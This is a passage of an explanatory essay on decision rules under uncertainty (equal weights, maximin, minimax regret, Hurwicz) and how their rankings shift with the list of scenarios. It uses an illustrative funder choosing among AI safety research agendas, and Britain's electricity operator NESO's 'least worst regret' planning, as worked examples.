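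Immunity to duplicates protects a funder much less than it seems to, because it applies only when every agenda has the same payoff against two threats, and no two of the funder's threats are like that. Maximin and minimax regret are both immune to duplicates, but the top-ranked agenda under each changed when the list of threats grew.

### Gustafsson's impossibility theorem

Gustafsson replies that Binmore's objection proves too much, because it would rule out every plausible rule. He shows that no rule can meet all five of these conditions:

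1. Expansion consistency: adding another option doesn't change how two options compare.
2. Pairwise state symmetry: if there are only two options, and they differ only in that two states have swapped payoffs, the options are equally good, provided neither state is more probable than the other.
3. State-individuation invariance: splitting a state into two duplicates doesn't change how two options compare. This is Milnor's condition.
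4. Strong dominance: an option that is at least as good in every state, and better in at least one, is preferable.
5. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

Binmore calls the first, second, third and fifth conditions indispensable, along with a weaker form of the fourth that applies only if one option is better in every state. The proof begins with two options and two states.

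| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 |

By symmetry, A and B are equally good. Now split State 2 into two duplicates, 2a and 2b.

| | State 1 | State 2a | State 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |

By the third condition, A and B are still equally good. Next, add an option C.

| | State 1 | State 2a | State 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
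| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 |

By expansion consistency, adding C doesn't affect the tie between A and B. When only B and C are available, they differ only in that States 1 and 2b have swapped payoffs, so symmetry makes them equally good. Expansion consistency means that they remain equally good when A is added back. Since A ties with B and B ties with C, A ties with C by transitivity. But C is as good as A in States 1 and 2b and better in State 2a, so C is preferable by strong dominance, and the five conditions therefore contradict one another.

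Each of the funder's rules breaks at least one condition. Equal weights break the third, because A and B both average 1.5 before the split, but A averages 1.33 and B 1.67 afterwards. Maximin breaks strong dominance, because all three options have a lowest payoff of 1, so it ranks C no higher than A. Minimax regret breaks strong dominance, because every option has a largest regret of 1, and it also breaks expansion consistency.

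The leximin rule avoids breaking strong dominance by adding a tie-breaker. If the worst payoffs are equal, it compares the second-worst, then the third-worst, and so on. This correctly puts C above A, but it also makes the rule sensitive to duplicates. A and B are tied before the split, but B ranks above A after it, because B's payoffs in ascending order are 1, 2, 2 and A's are 1, 1, 2.

The comparison of B with C is the step most open to attack, because it treats State 1 and State 2b as interchangeable even though State 2b is only part of State 2. Someone who thought States 1 and 2 equally likely would normally consider 2b less likely than State 1, and symmetry would no longer apply. Gustafsson discusses a related worry, that the symmetry condition relies on a hidden assumption of equal probabilities, and answers that maximin and minimax regret also satisfy the condition. This is a good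 answer to anyone who defends those rules, since swapping States 1 and 2b doesn't change the scores they give. It is less convincing to someone willing to say that a part is less likely than the whole, though that person is already using probabilities.

Another way to avoid this problem is to give up transitivity. Jaffray and Cohen (1980), in *Rational Behavior under Complete Ignorance*, require that choices stay the same when the description of the states changes, and find that indifference then can't always be transitive. In the example, a planner would be indifferent between A and B and between B and C, yet prefer C to A. This is tolerable for someone who has to choose only once, but awkward for a funder who wants to rank four agendas, because no position for B fits all three comparisons.

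The theorem is a strong defence of equal weights against the charge that they are uniquely arbitrary, but it doesn't make the list of threats less arbitrary. Gustafsson acknowledges this and says the problem remains for every plausible rule.

### Only the best and worst cases count

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz worked out what a ranking must give up to be unaffected by duplicates. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (Pettigrew 2020) gives a simplified version of his result with four conditions. Preferences are transitive. An option that is at least as good as another in every state is at least as good overall, and one that is better in every state is better overall. It doesn't matter which state yields which payoff. And if each of two options has the same payoff in one state as in another, merging those two states doesn't change how the options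 compare.

Together, these seemingly harmless conditions mean that only an option's best and worst payoffs matter. With three states, an option's payoffs can be written in order, as in (2, 7, 10). The proof starts with (2, 2, 10) and (2, 10, 10).

- Since the order of the payoffs doesn't matter, (2, 2, 10) is as good as (10, 2, 2).
- Neither (10, 2, 2) nor (2, 10, 10) distinguishes between the last two states. Merging those states turns the options into (10, 2) and (2, 10), which are equally good because they differ only in order.
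- So (2, 2, 10) is as good as (2, 10, 10).
- The option (2, 7, 10) is at least as good as (2, 2, 10) and no better than (2, 10, 10), so it must be equal to both.

The 7 in the middle could have been any number from 2 to 10. Pettigrew also notes that the conditions nearly contradict one another. Adding strong dominance would create a contradiction, because it makes (2, 10, 10) better than (2, 2, 10). Gustafsson independently found the same kind of contradiction.

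For the funder, this means that governance's 30 against gradual disempowerment counts for nothing, because it lies between the agenda's worst payoff of 4 and its best of 32. The remaining numbers don't settle the ranking either:

| | Best payoff | Worst payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative AI | 48 | 2 |
| Control | 40 | 3 |
| Governance | 32 | 4 |
| Interpretability | 30 | 8 |

The better an agenda's best payoff, the worse its worst payoff, so Hurwicz's conditions don't rank any of the four above another. A rule that he had already proposed earlier in 1951 does rank them, once the funder chooses a number α between 0 and 1 that says how much weight the best case should get. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) writes the score as

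α × best payoff + (1 − α) × worst payoff

Hurwicz's rule is the same as maximin when α is zero. On the four-threat list, interpretability wins if α is below a quarter and cooperative AI wins if it is above. Duplicating a threat doesn't change the ranking under Hurwicz's rule, but a real split can, just as it can under maximin. For example, when α is one half, control wins on the two-threat list with a score of 24, but cooperative AI wins on the four-threat list with 25.

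Minimax regret avoids Hurwicz's conclusion because it scores an agenda by comparing it with the others. Cooperative AI's largest regret, 31, comes from its payoff of 9 against a fast takeover, which is neither its best payoff nor its worst.

Pettigrew likes Hurwicz's approach but finds its focus on only the extremes too restrictive. A reader of the post suggested that the approach is limited to extremes because someone who won't assign probabilities to the states has no principled way to decide how much the middle cases should count. That seems right, and it is a serious problem for a funder, because most catastrophes on a long list will be middle cases for most agendas.

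One response is to drop the list of threats and describe each agenda only by the set of payoffs it might have. *A Characterization of Optimality Criteria for Decision Making under Complete Ignorance* (Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis, 2010) showed from two simple conditions that, for choices like this, again only the best and worst payoffs count. Dropping the list also destroys useful information. If one agenda would have payoffs of 10 and 6 against two threats, and another 8 and 4, the first is better whichever threat is real. Without the list, the funder can't tell this, because the second agenda might yield 8 against the threat where the first yields 6.

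### Looking for the right list

If the ranking has to depend on the list, the only option left is to find the best list. The most detailed one is a natural candidate. Using more detail works for tossed coins, where Laplace corrected d'Alembert's three cases by splitting one of them in two.

Norton's *Problems for Probability* explains why the method doesn't work in general. We can give the four outcomes of two coin tosses equal probabilities because we know how tossing works. If we know only that two coins are on display, a collector may have arranged them to show both sides, so equal probabilities would be a poor guess. In other cases there is no most detailed list. A book's cover could be any colour in the spectrum, and we can always divide a range of colours further. Giving equal ranges equal probabilities doesn't help, because ranges that are equal in wavelength are unequal in frequency,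 and we have no reason to prefer either measure.

AI threats have the same problem. Suppose the funder knows only that a fast takeover would last between one and four days. If the funder assumes every duration is equally likely, there is an even chance that the takeover lasts less than 2.5 days. The funder could just as well assume that every speed is equally likely, from a quarter of the takeover per day to all of it in one day. Then there is an even chance that it lasts less than 1.6 days.

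A privileged list might exist for some deeper reason, but Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, considers this far-fetched and suggests that the paradoxes might return for somebody who didn't know the reason. His solution is to stop representing complete ignorance by probabilities. Every outcome that is neither certain nor impossible gets the same degree of belief, and so does any combination of such outcomes, unless the combination is certain. A funder could then be equally ignorant about conflict, misuse and "conflict or misuse" without contradiction. This describes ignorance well, but it doesn't rank the agendas, because the funder can't multiply a payoff by a degree of belief that isn't a number.

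Sinn (1980), in *A Rehabilitation of the Principle of Insufficient Reason*, keeps equal probabilities but applies them to a tree, where each fork divides its probability equally among its branches. If the first fork separates fast takeover from everything else, and a second divides everything else into three, fast takeover gets a half and the others get a sixth each. The averages are then 24, 20, 17 and 14.5, the same as on the two-threat list, and further splits within "everything else" can't reduce the weight on fast takeover.

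But the tree is as arbitrary as the list. Another analyst might begin by separating sudden catastrophes from gradual ones. Gradual disempowerment then gets half the weight, and the other three threats get a sixth each. Governance ranks first with 23, and control ranks last with 11.7.

Sinn's answer for people who can't decide between two divisions is to make that choice the first fork. A funder torn between the two-threat and four-threat lists would give fast takeover the average of a half and a quarter, or three eighths. Control would then beat governance, 20 to 18.25. But the funder would still have to choose which lists to include, and that choice raises the same problem.

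Gustafsson considers a more principled test. Two states count as different only if some possible option has different outcomes in them, and two outcomes count as different unless rationality requires us to be indifferent between them. All four of the funder's threats pass, since governance alone has a different payoff under each. The test therefore rules out the two-threat list.

It also requires much more splitting. Suppose the funder considers dividing misuse into attacks with viruses and all other misuse, and each of the four agendas has the same payoff against both. If only the available agendas mattered, the funder would leave misuse whole. Then somebody proposes a fifth agenda, research on antiviral drugs, which would help against only one of the two. Misuse now needs two columns, and equal weights give it two fifths of the total instead of a quarter. The averages of the original four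 agendas change:

| | Misuse whole | Misuse split in two |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 19.5 | 22 |
| Cooperative AI | 17.25 | 14.2 |
| Control | 16 | 15.8 |
| Interpretability | 15 | 14.4 |

Cooperative AI falls from second place to last because of an unrelated proposal. This would violate expansion consistency, so Gustafsson's test has to include every possible option, even those nobody has proposed. The funder must therefore split misuse from the start.

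There is no obvious place to stop splitting threats. A drug might work against one family of viruses but not another, or a safeguard might work in one laboratory and fail in the next. For almost any division, somebody could devise an option whose outcome depends on it, and Gustafsson expects the number of states to become very large. Some divisions are harmless. For example, if every threat were split by the day of the week on which it begins, each would still have a quarter of the total weight. But details about viruses apply to misuse and not to gradual disempowerment, so splitting by such details would make the weights depend on how many the funder could think of for each threat.

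Maximin would have a different problem, because splitting a threat can only lower an agenda's worst payoff or leave it unchanged. A sufficiently detailed list would probably include, for each agenda, a case in which that agenda achieves nothing. For control, the case might be an attacker who runs a downloaded model on a private computer, and for governance, a foreign weapons laboratory beyond the reach of national law. Once every agenda has such a case, none can score above zero, and they all tie at zero if none does harm in any case.

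## Checking how fragile the reversals are

The funder's payoffs are rough, so a change of winner means little if it depends on one of them being exactly right. *The Green Book 2026*, the British Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, recommends checking this by calculating switching values. A switching value is how far one uncertain number would have to move before the preferred option stopped being the best. Under the guide, analysts should calculate at least the switching values for their preferred option.

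The funder can do the same, but has to check two rankings. The funder replaces one payoff with x, keeps the other fifteen, and finds the values of x for which both lists still have the same winners as before.

### One payoff at a time

Under equal weights, splitting the list changes the winner from control to governance. Let x be control's payoff against a fast takeover. On the two-threat list, control averages (x + 8) / 2 and the runner-up, interpretability, averages 20, so control wins if x is above 32. On the four-threat list, control averages (x + 24) / 4 and governance averages 19.5, so governance wins if x is below 54. The change from control to governance holds when x is between 32 and 54. Above 54, control wins on both lists. Below 32, the winner still changes, but from interpretability to governance.

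Under maximin, the winner changes from governance to interpretability because governance's payoff against multipolar conflict is only 4, while interpretability's lowest payoff on the four-threat list is 8. If governance's payoff against conflict were above 8, governance would win on both lists. The funder could raise it above 8 simply by counting treaties as governance, without learning anything new about AI. If counting treaties raised the payoff above 17, governance would win the four-threat list under all three rules.

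Under minimax regret, the winner changes from interpretability to cooperative AI. Let x now be cooperative AI's payoff against conflict. On the four-threat list, interpretability's largest regret is x − 8, and cooperative AI's is 31, from the fast-takeover column. The two are equal when x is 39, and interpretability wins on both lists when x is lower.

| Rule | Change of winner | Payoff tested | Funder's estimate | Change holds |
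|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | Control to governance | Control against fast takeover | 40 | Between 32 and 54 |
| Maximin | Governance to interpretability | Governance against conflict | 4 | Below 8 |
| Minimax regret | Interpretability to cooperative AI | Cooperative AI against conflict | 48 | Above 39 |

These payoffs explain each change most directly, but a smaller error in another payoff could also undo it. The smallest change to a single payoff that would give both lists the same winner is just over 14 points under equal weights, 9 under minimax regret and 2 under maximin. The 2-point change is to governance's payoff of 12 against a fast takeover. If that payoff is below 10, interpretability wins both lists, so the maximin reversal depends on the funder being able to tell a 12 from a 10.

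Nobody can estimate these payoffs that precisely. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on the best current methods. It notes that most work on catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative, which makes it hard to use for deciding which safeguards to prioritize. A ten-point margin of error would be optimistic for a table like the funder's, and only the equal-weight reversal would survive an error of that size in any one payoff. Even then, interpretability might replace control as the two-threat winner.

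Testing one payoff at a time also makes the rankings look less fragile than they are, because errors in several payoffs can add up. On the four-threat list under equal weights, governance leads cooperative AI by 19.5 to 17.25. If the funder had overestimated each of governance's payoffs by 1.25 points and underestimated each of cooperative AI's by the same amount, cooperative AI would lead by 18.5 to 18.25.

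### Improvements or final chances

Each payoff so far has been an improvement in the chance of avoiding catastrophe. The funder could instead record the final chance, which is the chance without the money plus the improvement. Suppose the chance without the money is 10 per cent for a fast takeover, 30 for gradual disempowerment, 30 for multipolar conflict and 50 for misuse. Like the payoffs, these numbers are illustrative.

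| | Fast takeover | Gradual disempowerment | Multipolar conflict | Misuse | Lowest final chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 50 | 33 | 36 | 65 | 33 |
| Interpretability | 40 | 40 | 38 | 62 | **38** |
| Governance | 22 | 60 | 34 | 82 | 22 |
| Cooperative AI | 19 | 40 | 78 | 52 | 19 |

On the two-threat list, the starting chance for "everything else" is the average of 30, 30 and 50, or 36.7.

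| | Fast takeover | Everything else | Lowest final chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 50 | 44.7 | **44.7** |
| Interpretability | 40 | 46.7 | 40 |
| Governance | 22 | 58.7 | 22 |
| Cooperative AI | 19 | 56.7 | 19 |

Under maximin, control now ranks first on the two-threat list. When the table held improvements, governance ranked first and control last. Interpretability still ranks first on the four-threat list, so splitting the threats changes the winner with both versions of the table.

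The other two rules rank the agendas exactly as before, because both have bonus invariance and a starting chance adds the same number to every payoff in its column. Every average rises by 23.3 points on the two-threat list and by 30 on the four-threat list. The regrets don't change at all, because the starting chance s cancels out:

(s + best payoff) − (s + agenda's payoff) = best payoff − agenda's payoff

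Maximin compares numbers from different columns, so the starting chance in each column matters. Control's smallest improvement on the two-threat list was 8 points, against everything else, but those points are now added to a starting chance of 36.7. Governance's 12 points against a fast takeover are added to a starting chance of only 10. Because that starting chance is so low, fast takeover becomes the worst case for every agenda except control, which is the best agenda against it.

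Whether a starting chance ought to matter is an old dispute. Luce and Raiffa (1957), in their textbook *Games and Decisions*, give an argument by the statistician Herman Rubin that it should not. Suppose a fair coin decides whether your choice will count. If it lands heads, you get the payoff of the option you chose:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 0 | −9 |
| Option B | −10 | 0 |

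If the coin lands tails, you get 1,000 in State 1 and nothing in State 2, whatever you chose. Since your choice makes no difference after tails, you should apparently choose as if the coin will land heads. Maximin violates this principle. It favours A in the table, where A's worst payoff is −9 and B's is −10. With the coin toss included, A's average payoff is 500 in State 1 and −4.5 in State 2, while B's is 495 in State 1 and 0 in State 2, so maximin favours B.

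A pessimist could reply that introducing the coin changed the state to fear from State 1 to State 2. Luce and Raiffa suspect that most people would find the second choice hard and could be talked into either option, but would choose A after hearing Rubin's argument.

Rubin's argument is a reason to distrust maximin, but a funder who uses the rule anyway should probably apply it to the final chances of avoiding catastrophe. Maximin is meant to guard against the worst outcome, and a chance that rises from 95 to 98 per cent is not a bad outcome, even though the improvement is only 3 points. However, calculating final chances requires four more guesses, and the ranking is sensitive to them. If the starting chance for a fast takeover were 15 per cent instead of 10, interpretability would beat control on the two-threat list by 45 to 44.7. It would then win on both lists, so the ranking would not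 reverse.

If every value in one column is lower than every value in the others, maximin ranks the options by that column alone. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, give the example of a firm whose best possible result in a recession is worse than its worst possible result in a boom. Maximin then ranks the firm's plans only by their results in a recession. Puppe and Schlag show that Milnor's conditions for maximin no longer single out that rule in such a case, because a rule that ranked plans only by their results in a boom would also meet them.

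The funder would be in the same position if the starting chance were zero for a fast takeover and 50 per cent for each of the other threats. No agenda would score above 40 against a fast takeover or below 52 against any other threat, so control would rank first on both lists and the other twelve payoffs would have no effect. Anderson and Zachary point out the same weakness in energy planning, where costs that the planner cannot influence may determine the choice.

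### Adding a fifth agenda

Minimax regret depends on which agendas are on the list, though not on the starting chances. Suppose someone proposes a fifth agenda, protecting society against biological and cyber attacks with measures such as better vaccines and more secure power grids. The funder estimates its payoff at 70 against misuse and 0 against the other three threats. This example doesn't use the starting chances above, because a payoff of 70 is possible only if the starting chance for misuse is 30 per cent or less.

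The best payoff against misuse rises from governance's 32 to 70, which adds 38 points to each original agenda's regret in that column.

| | Fast takeover | Gradual disempowerment | Multipolar conflict | Misuse | Largest regret | Largest regret before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0 | 27 | 42 | 55 | 55 | 42 |
| Interpretability | 10 | 20 | 40 | 58 | 58 | 40 |
| Governance | 28 | 0 | 44 | 38 | **44** | 44 |
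| Cooperative AI | 31 | 20 | 0 | 68 | 68 | **31** |
| Protecting society | 40 | 30 | 48 | 0 | 48 | |

The winner changes from cooperative AI to governance, although the funder doesn't choose the new agenda and hasn't changed any of the original sixteen payoffs. The original four agendas now rank in reverse order, but their order stays the same under the other two rules. The new agenda ranks second under equal weights, with an average payoff of 17.5, and last under maximin, with a lowest payoff of 0.

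The size of the new payoff matters too. As it increases, every one of the original agendas wins in turn:

| New agenda's payoff against misuse | Winner under minimax regret |
|---|---|
| Below 42 | Cooperative AI |
| 42 to 54 | Interpretability |
| 54 to 59 | Control |
| 59 to 80 | Governance |
| Above 80 | Protecting society |

So a funder unsure whether to score the new agenda 50 or 60 would also be unsure whether to fund interpretability or governance.

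Minimax regret violates Gustafsson's condition of expansion consistency, better known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Luce and Raiffa illustrate a violation with a doctor who has to say whether a patient has tuberculosis and decides that the patient does. When a nurse points out that "undecided" is also an allowed answer, the doctor changes the answer to say that the patient does not have it.

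In 1954, the statistician Herman Chernoff thought this a very serious objection to minimax regret. Anderson and Zachary also worry that people could exploit the weakness. They prove that any option that is strictly the best in at least one scenario can be made to win by adding another option that does extremely well in that scenario and badly in all the others. Each original option's largest regret then comes from that scenario, and the favoured option wins because it has the least regret there. Someone who wanted the funder to back governance could therefore propose the fifth agenda and exaggerate its benefits.

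Anderson and Zachary note that the rule is harder to manipulate if it measures each option against the median option instead of the best one, because a single extreme payoff hardly moves a median. That version wouldn't have helped here, because under it interpretability wins with four agendas and governance wins with five.

Another possible fix is to compare the agendas in pairs, so that a third option can't affect the result. With the funder's payoffs, cooperative AI beats each of the other three original agendas, and the new agenda beats all four. The new agenda's largest regret against governance is 30, compared with 38 for governance, although governance beats it when all five are compared. But Luce and Raiffa reject pairwise comparison because it can produce cycles, as in Anderson and Zachary's example with x, y and z. Anderson and Zachary also prove, under mild assumptions, that any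 rule based on regret that satisfies the independence condition is equivalent to choosing by expected payoff with some set of probabilities. A funder who wants to avoid probabilities therefore can't fix the problem without giving up regret.

Minimax regret does satisfy a weaker condition used by Puppe and Schlag, under which a new option can't change the ranking if, in every state, some existing option does at least as well. The fifth agenda would therefore have left the ranking unchanged if it had scored 32 or less against misuse. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that this condition also prevents decoys from changing the ranking. Decoys are options added only to make another option look good by being clearly worse than it.

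### Should regret depend on what was available?

Defenders of minimax regret accept that it violates the condition but deny that this is a fault. Hayashi (2008), in *Context dependence and consistency in dynamic choice under uncertainty*, explains that the rule is for people who worry about choosing wrongly, and that what counts as wrong depends on what they could have chosen. Before the fifth agenda existed, a funder who backed cooperative AI and then faced misuse fell 30 points short of the best available choice. Now the same decision falls 68 points short because the funder has passed up a much better opportunity, and a rule meant to limit missed opportunities should reflect that.

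Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, observes that Chernoff gave no reason for his view beyond his own feeling about what is reasonable. Manski is concerned with whether violating the condition makes people worse off. He argues that it doesn't lead them to choose a dominated option, because a unique minimax-regret choice is never dominated. Avoiding dominated options is a fairly weak requirement, since all four of the funder's original agendas meet it.

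The defence creates a problem when a decision takes more than one meeting. Suppose the board compares all five agendas, prefers governance, and drops the fifth agenda, which it doesn't plan to fund. When the board meets again to approve the grant, it considers only the original four, and cooperative AI now ranks first under minimax regret. Hayashi proves that this kind of conflict is unavoidable, because a person's plans can be fully consistent over time only if their choices don't depend on which other options are available.

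A new option may also provide information, which is a better reason to change one's mind. In another example from Luce and Raiffa, a man in an unfamiliar restaurant orders salmon because he doesn't trust the kitchen with a steak. The waiter then mentions that snails and frogs' legs are also available. The man hates both, but he switches to steak because restaurants that serve them tend to be good. Similarly, the funder might learn something about how misuse would happen from a serious proposal to protect society against biological attack. The funder should then revise the payoffs against misuse directly, rather than rely on regret to account for the new information.

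Hayashi's defence is convincing if the funder could fund the fifth agenda and believes the figure of 70. It is much weaker if the proposal is speculative or comes from someone with a stake in the result. A board that uses minimax regret should therefore decide which agendas are real candidates before it calculates anything, and keep that list unchanged until it has made the grant.

### Signs of a fragile ranking

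A ranking may rest on one cell if:

- the winner changes when a single payoff moves by less than the funder's margin of error, as with governance's 12 against a fast takeover under maximin;
- the deciding payoff depends on a definition, such as whether governance includes treaties.

It may rest on one column if:

- deleting the column changes the winner. Without multipolar conflict, the four-threat list has the same winners as the two-threat list under maximin and minimax regret;
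- most agendas have their lowest payoff or largest regret in the same column;
- adding the same number to every payoff in the column changes the ranking, which can happen only under maximin.

It may rest on one extra option if:

- removing an agenda that the funder wouldn't choose changes the order of the others;
- one agenda is far ahead of the rest against a single threat and does little against the others.

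## A real case: planning Britain's electricity supply

Britain's electricity system operator, formerly National Grid and now the National Energy System Operator (NESO), has used minimax regret since the mid-2010s for decisions that cost billions of pounds. It calls the method "least worst regret". One of its jobs is to recommend how much generating capacity the government should secure for a future winter. Nobody knows how cold that winter will be or how many promised power stations won't be available, so the operator draws up a list of scenarios, which play the same role as the funder's threats. Each scenario calls for a different capacity, and the government's advisers on the EMR Panel suggested using least worst regret to choose one.

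### Two scenarios out of nineteen

National Grid's 2015 report dealt with the winter of 2019–20. It had five main scenarios and 14 variations on them. In each scenario, the cost in pounds of securing x megawatts (MW) was

17,000 × expected shortfall in megawatt-hours + 49,000 × x

The first part falls quickly as x grows, because extra power stations make shortages rarer and smaller, while the second part rises steadily. Each scenario therefore has a cheapest capacity, and regret grows as x moves away from it in either direction.

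Zachary (2016), in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, calculated that least worst regret gives a capacity of 47.8 gigawatts (GW). National Grid recommended 47.9 GW because it considered only 19 capacities, one matched to each scenario. The 47.8 GW result is determined by only two scenarios, both minor variations. "Slow Progression Low Demand" needs the least capacity and "Consumer Power Cold" needs the most.

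At low capacities, the cold scenario has the largest regret because shortages are expensive, and adding capacity reduces it. At high capacities, the low-demand scenario has the largest regret because customers pay for power stations they don't need, and adding capacity increases it. The largest regret is therefore smallest where the two curves cross. The other 17 scenarios have lower regret at that point, so they could change or disappear without affecting the answer, as long as none became more extreme than these two.

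Anderson and Zachary prove more generally that if a decision consists of n numbers that can vary continuously, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the choice, under mild conditions on the shape of the costs. This is true of both minimax regret and maximin. A planner's choice of capacities for three power lines would thus depend on at most four scenarios, even if the list had a thousand. The limit doesn't apply to yes-or-no choices, such as picking one agenda out of four. Anderson and Zachary give an example with three projects and five scenarios in which removing any one scenario changes the selection.

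In 2015 the choice of rule hardly mattered, because the scenarios' regret curves had nearly the same shape, shifted along the capacity scale, and were spaced fairly evenly between the extremes. Zachary found that equal weights on all 19 scenarios give 48.0 GW, and equal weights on the five main ones give 47.7 GW.

### The scenario that added a gigawatt

A year later the list mattered more. National Grid recommended 53.8 GW for the winter of 2017–18. Kvekvetsia (2016), in *Methods for Planning Under Uncertainty*, gives a simplified version of the calculation, without the scenarios that made no difference. In the non-delivery scenario, 2.8 GW of expected capacity fails to appear. These are the costs:

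| | Warm winter | Base case | Cold winter | Non-delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 GW | 2,558 | 2,734 | 2,950 | 3,863 |
| 52.8 GW | 2,598 | 2,651 | 2,727 | 3,050 |
| 53.8 GW | 2,640 | 2,664 | 2,705 | 2,871 |
| 55.6 GW | 2,725 | 2,730 | 2,739 | 2,788 |

Kvekvetsia prints no unit, but it must be millions of pounds. At £49,000 per MW, 51 GW costs £2,499 million, which leaves £59 million for expected shortages in a warm winter. Subtracting the lowest cost in each column gives the regrets:

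| | Warm winter | Base case | Cold winter | Non-delivery | Largest regret | Largest without non-delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 GW | 0 | 83 | 245 | 1,075 | 1,075 | 245 |
| 52.8 GW | 40 | 0 | 22 | 262 | 262 | **40** |
| 53.8 GW | 82 | 13 | 0 | 83 | **83** | 82 |
| 55.6 GW | 167 | 79 | 34 | 0 | 167 | 167 |

Under this rule, 53.8 GW is the best choice when all four scenarios are included, but 52.8 GW is best if the non-delivery scenario is removed. The extra gigawatt costs £49 million a year, and National Grid's case for it under this rule depends on including that scenario.

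Deleting the scenarios one at a time shows how the three rules differ. The table lists costs, so maximin here means choosing the option with the lowest maximum cost.

| Scenarios | Equal weights | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 53.8 GW | 55.6 GW | 53.8 GW |
| Without warm winter | 53.8 GW | 55.6 GW | 55.6 GW |
| Without base case | 53.8 GW | 55.6 GW | 53.8 GW |
| Without cold winter | 53.8 GW | 55.6 GW | 53.8 GW |
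| Without non-delivery | 52.8 GW | 53.8 GW | 52.8 GW |

The non-delivery scenario affects the result under every rule. Minimax regret also depends on the warm winter scenario, at the other extreme. The base case, which planners presumably studied most carefully, doesn't affect the result under any rule.

National Grid defended least worst regret by saying that it works without probabilities, provided the cases cover a range of "credible outcomes". Kvekvetsia replies that somebody still has to decide whether a scenario is likely enough to include. If the other three scenarios are equally likely, 53.8 GW has the lowest expected cost when the probability of non-delivery is between about 6 and 42 per cent. 52.8 GW is best below that range and 55.6 GW above it. A planner who includes non-delivery without giving it a probability therefore gets the same answer as one who thinks it moderately likely.

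### The regulator's objection

The operator also used least worst regret to decide which improvements to the transmission network should go ahead each year. In December 2015 the energy regulator, Ofgem, complained about a scenario called Gone Green, which assumed rapid growth in green energy. According to Kvekvetsia, Ofgem thought the scenario increasingly over-optimistic and warned that, combined with least worst regret, it could lead to inefficient plans. A single doubtful scenario could lead the operator to approve a power line too early, or to approve one that hardly anybody needed.

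NESO, the operator, replied in its *Network Options Assessment Methodology Review*. It conceded that the balance between the strongest and weakest cases for building determines the result, but it kept the rule because scenario probabilities would be subjective and open to abuse. It added two safeguards. A committee would decide the unclear cases with Ofgem observers present, and analysts would calculate how probable each scenario had to be for an investment to make sense. The second safeguard uses probabilities to check a rule that was meant to avoid them.

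Minimax regret can also give odd results in network planning. Suppose that building a line costs £3 million more than not building it if demand is low, and saves £4 million if demand is high. The largest regret is £3 million with the line and £4 million without it, so the planner builds it. Now suppose there are two such lines, which face the same demand but don't affect each other's costs or savings. The largest regret is £8 million if the planner builds neither, £6 million if the planner builds both, and £4 million if the planner builds one. Anderson and Zachary use this example to show that a planner builds both lines when considering them separately, but only one when considering them together.

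### The 2025 review

By 2024 NESO wanted a different method for its new Centralised Strategic Network Plan (CSNP). NESO was replacing its range of scenarios with a single pathway for the nearer term, and it doubted that least worst regret would suit either this change or the need to invest ahead of demand. Palmer, Lincoln and colleagues (2025) reviewed the alternatives in *CSNP* and found that results under least worst regret often depend, in ways that are hard to foresee, on exactly which scenarios planners choose.

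Dent, Wilson and Zachary (2025), in a companion note with the same title, call the rule's objectivity "illusory", since every scenario has to be either on the list or off it. They also reject a version that multiplies each regret by a weight for its scenario, because the weights can't be interpreted as probabilities. They point out that in capacity planning, changing the weights has no effect until an extreme scenario's weight is low enough, and then that scenario drops out altogether. Similarly, with the 2016 table, National Grid could have cut the weight on non-delivery to a third of the others' and still chosen 53.8 GW, but at three tenths it would have chosen 52.8 GW.

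Palmer and colleagues scored four methods on 16 criteria, giving the most weight to how easily people could explain the results. Robust Bayesian analysis, which they recommended, came first, and least worst regret came second. Analysts using robust Bayesian analysis give each scenario a probability, calculate each option's expected cost, and then repeat the calculation with many other sets of probabilities. An option is robust if it is the cheapest, or close to it, under every plausible set.

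The worked example used data representative of an earlier network decision. It had four scenarios and five possible improvements, A to E, which could be combined in 32 ways. Least worst regret favoured building all five, with a largest regret of £1.5 million. Building all five was also cheapest under 99.4 per cent of the sets of scenario probabilities. In the remaining sets, the scenario labelled CT had a probability below 10 per cent, so planners who thought CT more likely than that could ignore them.

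Palmer and colleagues then raised the cost of building all five by £10 million, only 0.04 per cent, in one scenario, labelled FS. Least worst regret now favoured leaving out D. The new method also favoured leaving out D, but only under 57 per cent of the sets of probabilities. That share rose to 84 per cent if planners thought FS at least 40 per cent likely.

The two methods therefore agreed in both examples. Robust Bayesian analysis had the advantage of showing that the first decision was safe and the second was close. Least worst regret gave a single winner each time, although planners could have found the second decision's weakness by varying the costs.

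Each percentage is the share of the probability sets tried in which an option is best. It is not the chance that the decision is right, although Palmer and colleagues call it "confidence" and suggest presenting it to the public that way. The percentages also depend on how the scenarios are listed. Suppose an option is best whenever scenario 1 has a probability above one half. With two scenarios, and all sets of probabilities sampled evenly, the option is best in half of the sets. If the analysts split scenario 2 into two duplicates, the option is best in only a quarter. The tipping point is still one half, so it is more useful to report than the percentage.

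The review kept much of the old approach. Planners would still write scenarios, estimate the cost of every option in each one, and look at regrets, but they would average the regrets using stated probabilities instead of looking only at the largest. As Dent and colleagues explain, the option with the lowest expected cost always has the lowest expected regret too, because the two differ by the same amount for every option.

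### What the operator has done since

NESO has not fully adopted the recommendation. For electricity, NESO's *Centralised Strategic Network Plan Methodology* (2026) sets out a cost-benefit analysis based on one chosen energy pathway. Planners will then vary assumptions such as building costs, delivery dates and the weather, and may test the design against other pathways. Ofgem attached two conditions in its *Approval of NESO's CSNP Methodology*. The first full plan is due by the end of 2028, according to New Power's *New generation cost data delays NESO spatial plans*.

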